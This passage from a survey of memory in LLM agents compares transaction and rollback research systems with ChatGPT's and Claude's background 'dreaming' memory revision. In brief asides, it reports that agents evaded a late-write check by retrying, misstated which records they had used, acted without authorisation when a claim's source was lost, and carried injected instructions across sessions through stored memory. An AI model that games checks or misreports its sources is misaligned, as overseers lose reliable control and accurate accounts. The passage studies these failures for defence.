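The other classical method is a lock, which an agent takes before it reads a record so that others can't change it. A version check finds a conflict only after the agent has done its work, so *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks when wasting a model call is worse than missing a contribution. *CoAgent* (2026) finds both methods a poor fit because agents read widely and most overlaps, such as a new line in a log file that an agent happened to scan, don't matter. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes simpler systems in which only one agent may write, or nothing is stored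 until a task is over.

To recover from crashes, *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) saves a map of the current version of every record before an update. If the store fails a consistency check after it reopens, MemTxn restores the whole map. One update can change several entries, including the new version and the pointer to it, so undoing only one of them can leave a mixture of old and new. In tests with simulated faults, restoring the whole map worked, while undoing a single entry left mixed states. The method is not guaranteed to work with several simultaneous writers, and restoring the whole map could erase another agent's good write.

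### Accepted, pending and rejected claims

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, use the word "transaction" more loosely, for a single update by a single writer. An update starts with one incoming statement and changes up to three lists: accepted facts, pending claims, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims. Their system, MemTact, chooses one of five actions:

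| Action | Example | What happens to the new statement |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Dana mentions playing the cello | Accepted |
| Revise | Dana reports a new job title | Accepted; the old title moves to the history |
| Ignore | Dana repeats that she works at the museum | Discarded |
| Reject | An email gives a job title that Dana's contract contradicts | Kept in the history as rejected |
| Defer | A colleague says Dana may get a promotion | Pending |

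The last three leave the accepted facts unchanged, but only "defer" keeps the claim open for later evidence.

MemTact detects a conflict by comparing the statement with up to 16 stored records, picking the record the statement concerns, and estimating how well the evidence supports each side. It has no rollback, but the history keeps the old value after a revision.

During training, MemTact tries all five actions on the same starting memory and scores each result against the correct one:

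$$Q(a) = 0.55\,S_{\text{accepted}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{pending}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{history}}$$

Each $S$ measures how well one list matches the correct list, from 0 to 1. Training pushes the model to choose action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/0.2}$. Suppose the right action is "defer", which scores 1. "Ignore" gets only the pending list wrong. If $S_{\text{pending}}$ is 0 as a result, "ignore" scores 0.75, and its target probability is about 3.5 times lower than that of "defer". Accepting the claim would score 0.20, so training discourages it much more strongly than ignoring the claim.

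Xiao and colleagues tested MemTact on 542 examples against five other methods, including versions of Mem0 and MemGPT, all running on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | MemTact | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Entire memory correct after one update | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Newly accepted facts that were wrong to accept | 25.3% | 28.4% |
| Rejected claims handled correctly | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Entire memory correct after 200 updates | 14.8% | 10.3% |

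The gains are small, at 16 examples in the first row and apparently one in the third. A quarter of the facts that MemTact newly accepted didn't belong in memory. Mem0 also did slightly better than MemTact on questions about updated information (41.9 against 39.3 on a word-overlap score). The table does show how errors build up when each update starts from the result of the last.

Finding the right record seems to be harder than choosing the action. Without training on finding the record, the share of fully correct memories fell by 7.6 points, while the score for choosing actions fell by only 1.2. The experiments include no simultaneous writers or crashes, and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure the overhead in time or tokens.

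### MemTX: no action on a tentative belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, stay closer to databases. Their rule is that storing a statement doesn't yet make it a belief that agents may act on. Suppose a support agent looks up an order and notes that it qualifies for a refund:

1. MemTX opens a transaction and takes a snapshot of the records the agent can see.
2. It stores the note as tentative, and other agents normally can't read it.
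3. When the agent asks to commit the note, MemTX checks its evidence, its dates, any conflict with other records, and whether anyone has withdrawn a record it came from.
4. Until the agent commits or cancels the note, MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as paying the refund.
5. If someone later withdraws the note, MemTX also withdraws or sets aside whatever agents derived from it.

MemTX uses fixed rules to settle conflicts between two values of the same attribute. If the other value arrived after the snapshot, the new write is late and fails. Otherwise, MemTX keeps the value from the source with more authority. If two different sources have equal authority, it holds the new value for the user to review.

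The main test had 90 scenarios. Sixty contained a trap, such as a false tool result or a late write, and in the other 30 the agent should have gone ahead. Li and colleagues also wrote 56 harder scenarios and 24 refund cases. The strongest baseline was usually Cordon, an earlier transaction system that they had extended to withdraw derived records.

| Test | MemTX | Cordon with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
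| Main scenarios, Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Main scenarios, GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Harder scenarios, GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Refund cases with a harmful action, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 25% |

MemTX was the only one of nine methods with no harmful actions on any of the five models tested. These results probably overstate its advantage, since Li and colleagues built the scenarios around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent and rebuilt the competing systems themselves. Its overhead was modest, with up to 14% more tokens than the other methods and response times within their range.

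Agents could also get around the check for late writes by retrying. The retry opened a new transaction whose snapshot already included the rival value, so the write no longer counted as late. The decision then depended on authority alone. On three of the five models, retrying defeated the check for every method.

### TRACE: what a returning agent may still use

MemTX checks a record when an agent commits it, but a record can go out of date while its owner is away. In an example from *TRACE*, a travel agent leaves a shared project with a complete itinerary. While it is away, the others change the hotel, the railway reschedules the train, and nobody settles the pickup time.

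TRACE saves the information an agent had when it left. When the agent returns, TRACE compares this with everything that changed in between. It first removes records that someone has explicitly replaced. A model then looks for changes that might undermine other records, and a second check decides whether each one does. The remaining records must pass four tests: the agent is allowed to see them, they are current, they apply to its task, and their sources are on file. TRACE then assembles a limited set of the records that pass, covering the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them, it blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

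In the experiments, one agent left, four others changed the shared records, and then the first agent came back. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-122B. In the STALE cases, a change to one attribute undermines another.

| Test | TRACE | MemTX | Empty memory on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memora, mostly explicit changes | 65.2% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| STALE, implicit changes | 52.3% | 30.0% | 15.8% |
| ManBench-Return, valid records kept | 96.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
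| ManBench-Return, outdated records rejected | 98.8% | 50.0% | 100% |

TRACE helps with implicit changes but adds nothing when someone has stated the change. On ManBench-Return, which is about wrong beliefs that spread through a group, MemTX succeeded when the returning agent's memory was outdated and failed when it was still valid. The test used a reimplementation of MemTX, which wasn't designed for returning agents. Keeping the valid records didn't improve the final answers. An agent with an empty memory got 96.4% right, compared with 94.3% for one with TRACE.

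TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as MemTX. On a smaller set of STALE cases, TRACE scored 58.9%, while CUPMem, which checks related memories whenever a fact changes, scored 80.6%. CUPMem used four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE's accuracy on this set fell from 73.3% to 43.3% as absences grew longer.

### False statements that break no rule

A database enforces the rules its designer has declared. If every order must belong to a customer, for example, it rejects an order without one. "Dana lives in Bergen" breaks no such rule, even if Dana lives in Oslo, and atomicity only ensures that the store saves the false statement completely or not at all.

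MemTxn also requires each update to cite a passage that contains every word of the new value in the same order. In a test, this rule accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 that Cui and colleagues had corrupted by adding a negation, swapping words or reordering them. But it would also accept an update that gives Dana's home as Bergen and cites "My brother has moved to a flat by the harbour in Bergen," because the word "Bergen" appears there. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't establish who a statement is about or whether the source is right.

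Consolidation can make this worse by removing signs of doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and LangMem conversations in which someone mentions that Alice has become an administrator, a role she later loses. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated their records, and an access-control agent granted none of 16 requests that exceeded her rights. When the change happened in a conversation that neither product received, both still recorded, without qualification, that Alice was an administrator. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

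Across five models, agents wrongly granted 81% of requests when the record said "Alice's clearance is admin", but between 0% and 40% when it said she was "probably" an administrator. Marking the record "unverified" didn't reliably prevent the mistake. Telling agents not to trust the record made them refer every request to a person, even when the record was right. When they could check a staff directory, the three models tested decided correctly every time. The scenarios were small and artificial, and the directory was always right, but the results suggest that an agent shouldn't base an important decision on one stored sentence.

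They also cast doubt on using a writer's confidence as evidence. MemTX accepts most records if the writer reports a confidence of at least 0.6. The rules in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* keep an agent's stated confidence for later audits but never use it to settle a conflict.

Summaries can also omit who said something. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or gives an instruction. In the other, the same claim comes only from a document, a tool or the assistant. The researchers tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from real products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from other sources were stored as if they were the user's own. On average, this happened to 17.8%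 of the claims from other sources. Another 74.0% were never stored, and only 8.2% were stored with the necessary sign of their origin.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it. The benchmark allows the action only if the claim came from the user.

| What the agent received | Acted without authorisation | Acted with authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
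| The claim, with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a separate label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |

Without a source, the agents couldn't tell the two cases apart. A label in its own field worked far better than a phrase in the text. In a complete system where a model assigned the labels, they reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, with no loss on authorised tasks.

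When an agent automatically stores untrusted content, instructions injected in one session can also influence later sessions, as Xu, Dai and Zhang point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026).

### Removing what came from a bad record

One way to undo a bad write is to return the whole memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot after every write, with a short description of the change. A user can ask in plain language to undo something, and the system searches the descriptions for the right snapshot. Restoring it removes everything that followed from the mistake, but also everything true that the agent has learned since. If a false hotel budget entered the store in March and Dana reported the hazelnut allergy in April, going back to February also deletes the record of the allergy.

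Selective repair needs provenance. Suppose the false budget came from a forwarded email, and the agent used it in three ways:

| Derived from the email | Other source | What MemTX does when someone withdraws the email's record |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana can afford the Harbour Hotel" | None | Withdraws it |
| A summary of Dana's travel habits | Dana's request for quiet rooms | Sets it aside, to be rebuilt from the request |
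| A hotel booking | None | Logs that someone must cancel it, or that it is irreversible |

The allergy stays, because no link leads from the email to it. The same links would show what else to remove if Dana asked the agent to delete the email. But MemTX can remove too much because, unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, it withdraws a derived belief even if another source still supports it.

If the summary doesn't list its sources, the system can't find it by following links from the email. Someone would have to search every summary for traces of the budget, and might not recognize a phrase such as "prefers expensive hotels" as one. Even after finding the summary, they couldn't tell which other sentences came from the email, or rebuild the summary without that email.

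Few systems attempt memory transactions. *Always-On Agents* counts 27 of 435 works that offer some form of rollback, and even fewer can reverse effects outside the memory, such as payments.

MemTX depends on agents to declare their sources, which they don't always do. In one group of its harder scenarios, an agent copies private information into a shared summary. GPT-5.5 did this without naming the private record as a source, so MemTX had no link to check. All nine methods failed all of these cases on every model.

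Software can record sources without the agent's help. S-Bus logs each record that an agent requests, but in a single step these requests covered only 26% of the records the agent referred to. A log kept for a whole session covered nearly all the records that agents said they had used. But according to two separate checks, the agents hadn't used between a third and a half of the records they said they had, so a repair that followed such a log would also remove records unaffected by the mistake.

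## ChatGPT and Claude: memory revised in the background

In both ChatGPT and agents built on Claude, a language model rewrites stored memories between conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both call this dreaming. ChatGPT starts using the rewritten memory without waiting for approval and shows the user a summary of it. For Claude agents, the model writes to a separate store, which a developer can inspect before any agent uses it. Most of the evidence that dreaming helps comes from the two companies and their customers.

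### From saved notes to a written profile

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It forgot anything it hadn't written down, and many notes went out of date.

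The notes could also conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. Neither note mentions the other, so this is the kind of implicit conflict that STALE tests.

In April 2025, OpenAI added the first dreaming process. It read past chats in the background and drew memories from them, including facts the user hadn't asked ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI kept the saved notes because dreaming wasn't yet good enough to work without them.

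The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, is meant to replace the notes. It writes a prose profile of the user, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which made it practical to offer them dreaming too.

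### A trip that ends without a message

Suppose Dana tells ChatGPT in May that she is going to Singapore in July. By August the note is out of date. Mem0's 2025 design and Graphiti revise a stored fact when a new statement arrives, but Dana has written nothing that contradicts the note. In OpenAI's example, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

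In another OpenAI example, an expired fact spoils an unrelated request for takeaway food that is still available tonight. With the outdated memory, ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. With the updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California, where it is still Saturday. The home address may well be the older record, so a rule that always selects the newest location could fail here, as it would with Dana's remark about living in Copenhagen for a week.

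Changing "going" to "went" assumes that the trip took place. If Dana's trip fell through and she never mentioned it, the revision would replace a true record of her plan with a false statement that she went. OpenAI describes no check for this. A more cautious note would be "In May 2026, Dana planned to visit Singapore in July 2026", which stays true either way. The reader model could compare those dates with today's to determine that July had passed, without any background revision. This works only if the note contains full dates. OpenAI's other example, a birthday party "next Saturday", becomes useless without a record of when the user wrote it.

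### OpenAI's three scores

OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals:

- **Carrying facts forward.** A user asks what equipment would work with "my photography setup", and ChatGPT has to use what it knows about the user's camera.
- **Following preferences.** A vegetarian user asks for meal ideas, and ChatGPT should suggest vegetarian ones.
- **Staying current.** The right answer depends on how much time has passed.

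| Goal | 2024: saved notes | 2025: notes and first dreaming process | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Most of these figures appear in The Decoder's report. The 55.3% comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* and the 9.4% from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. The 9.4% is the least certain, because AI Tool Briefing wrongly reports that OpenAI has no 2025 score for staying current.

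If the 9.4% is right, the first dreaming process raised the score for staying current by more (42.8 points) than Dreaming V3 did (22.9 points). The other two scores also rose more in the first step. Some of that early gain may have little to do with revising old facts. The 2024 system stored few facts that users hadn't asked it to save, so it may have failed many questions because it had no relevant note. Dreaming V3 still roughly halved the error rate for staying current, from 47.8% to 24.9%.

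OpenAI explains the tests through examples but has not published the full set of questions, the number of questions, the grading method, or which language model answered them in each of the three conditions. The choice of model could matter a great deal, as it did on STALE. If OpenAI used a newer model with the newer memory, some of the improvement may come from the model.

OpenAI also gives no breakdown of the errors, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT repeated an outdated fact, had no record of the fact, or dropped one that was still true. OpenAI describes the third score as covering only questions affected by the passage of time, so the 75.1% may not apply to a change like Dana's move to Oslo. AI Tool Briefing, however, treats the score as accuracy on any fact that changes, such as a new job.

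Some users have complained about the new system on OpenAI's forum. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a subscriber who had used ChatGPT daily for over a year writes that they now have to remind it repeatedly of important memories, and that information from months ago reappears in the summary. Another post, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, objects that a summary can't preserve precise instructions that a user chose to save, such as writing standards or operating procedures.

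Two posts can't show how common these problems are, and dissatisfied users are more likely to post. The second complaint is still plausible, because a summary has to leave something out. If it leaves out an exception to a user's writing standard, ChatGPT will apply the standard in the wrong places. The lessons in ARC-AGI Stream lost their conditions in much the same way when a model rewrote them.

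### Correcting what ChatGPT remembers

By October 2026, users who had the setting could switch back to the saved notes, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Those who kept the new system could type a correction into the memory summary or tell ChatGPT in a chat that something was out of date.

The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, so Dana might get an answer based on Lisbon even if the summary doesn't mention it. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists sources, such as a past chat or an email from a connected account, but that list can be incomplete too.

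Deleting a fact takes more work than correcting it, because the same fact can exist in several places. Suppose Dana wants ChatGPT to forget a medical appointment. OpenAI advises removing such information from each place where it appears:

- the memory summary
- the saved notes
- current and archived chats
- files that the user has uploaded
- connected apps, such as Gmail

If Dana deletes only the chat, a saved note about the appointment may remain. If she deletes everything in the summary and turns memory off, the old chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory back on. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the appointment up, but it doesn't delete the source.

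OpenAI warns that deletions and updates can take time to spread through the system, but doesn't say how long this usually takes. If Dana corrects her city and immediately opens a new chat, ChatGPT may still use her old city. Logs of deleted notes can remain for up to 30 days.

### How a dream works for Claude agents

Anthropic offers dreaming to developers who build agents on its Claude Managed Agents platform. An agent's memory store there consists of files, which Claude reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other work. Several agents can share a store, and developers can give some of them read-only access. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can also restore earlier versions, as some of the research systems for memory transactions allow.

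Agents add to these files as they work, usually with only the current task in view. Over many sessions, the store fills up with "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries", in the words of Anthropic's *Dreams*. A dream is a separate job that tidies the store:

1. The developer selects a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and the Claude model that will do the work. The developer can also add instructions, such as to focus on coding style.
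2. The system makes a copy of the store.
3. The model reads the stored memories and the transcripts of the sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns that it finds across the sessions.
4. After a few minutes to a few hours, the new store is ready. The original has not changed.
5. The developer inspects the new store, then either gives it to agents in later sessions or discards it.

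The instructions guide what the model focuses on, but requests to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so a developer who wants such a change has to edit the new store directly. If a dream fails or the developer cancels it, the developer can still inspect the partly written store.

Suppose the museum's staff use several agents to file expense claims. One agent records that a hotel claim failed without the manager's approval, and another records that a taxi claim went through without it. A dream that reads both sessions could connect the two results, which neither agent could do alone. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes this as a main use of dreaming, along with finding recurring mistakes and shared team preferences.

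Because the old store is kept, the developer can test the new one before any agent relies on it, which is also an advantage of static RAG. But Anthropic also lets developers set dreaming to update memory automatically, and then a bad merge can reach the agents before anyone has looked at it.

Agents may also keep writing to the old store while a dream runs. The new store will probably lack whatever they learn in that time, because the model is working from a copy. The developer can attach both stores to later sessions, but this brings back the duplicates and outdated entries that the dream removed.

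### Whether dreaming improves the memory

Anthropic's main published evidence for dreaming comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Anthropic reports that in Harvey's tests, agents with dreaming remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools, and their completion rate rose about sixfold. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate must have been about 17% or lower. A few correct notes can help a lot when agents fail most of their tasks for the same few reasons, but an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time has much less to gain.

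Other customers' figures concern memory in general. According to Anthropic, the retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer errors on the first attempt and 27% lower cost. These figures don't show whether a dream would improve on the memories the agents wrote themselves.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which presents a competing method called MemDream, criticises Claude's dreaming for not testing whether its changes help with later questions. Anthropic's documentation describes no such test, so developers have to run their own. The paper also incorrectly calls Claude's merges and deletions permanent, when a dream never changes the original store.

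*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a research system and tests its memory store before and after dreaming, a kind of comparison that neither company has published. The test uses FactConsolidation, the long list of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. Timestamps were removed from the retrieved records, so the reader model couldn't use dates to choose the current version. Accuracy rose after dreaming and reached 92.0% on questions that need a single fact. Dreaming also moved about a fifth of the active memories into an archive.

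This is good evidence that a background process can retire old versions when the new facts are stated outright. It is weaker evidence for changes that a model has to infer, such as Dana's old gym or the sprained ankle. It also comes from comparing a store before and after dreaming, while a product may revise the same user's memory for years.

Repeated revision could become a problem for Claude agents because each dream can read at most 100 sessions. An agent with 1,000 sessions would need ten dreams to cover them. If each dream starts from the previous result, the model rewrites the store ten times. Repeated rewriting made lessons worse in ARC-AGI Stream, but large batches did less harm than small ones, so ten dreams of 100 sessions should be safer than a rewrite after every session. The developer can also keep the transcripts and an early version of the store, and start again if the results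 get worse.

### Delay, cost and control

| | ChatGPT | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after a revision | The revised memory and the original chats | The new store, the old store and the session transcripts |
| Who can inspect the result | The user, through an incomplete summary | The developer, who can read all the files |
| Who can correct it | The user, by typing a correction | The developer, by editing the files |
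| Time before a change takes effect | Not stated | A few minutes to a few hours, plus any wait for the dream to start |
| Cost | Part of the user's plan | The chosen model's usual price per token |

The delay matters less for Claude agents than the table suggests. If Dana tells an agent that she has moved to Oslo, the agent can write this to its store during the conversation, and the next dream can deal with the Lisbon record. Until then, the store may contain both cities.

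A dream's cost grows roughly with the number and length of the sessions it reads. At LongMemEval's rate of about 2,500 tokens per session, 100 sessions total about 250,000 tokens, and an agent that writes software or reads legal files may produce far more. Anthropic recommends starting with a small batch and checking the result before paying for a larger one.

Merging can also make a memory harder to trace. The log shows which session wrote each entry, but if a dream merged material from five sessions into one entry, the log probably lists the dream's own session rather than the original five. A developer who doubts the entry can look for the original sessions in the dream's transcript, which Anthropic keeps.

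With ChatGPT, Dana can correct the memories stored about her. If she uses a company's travel agent built on Claude, only the company's developers can open the memory store, unless they give her a way to see it. If she asks them to delete her passport number, they have to check the old store, the new store, the transcripts of her sessions and the transcript of the dream, where the model may have read the number while tidying the store.
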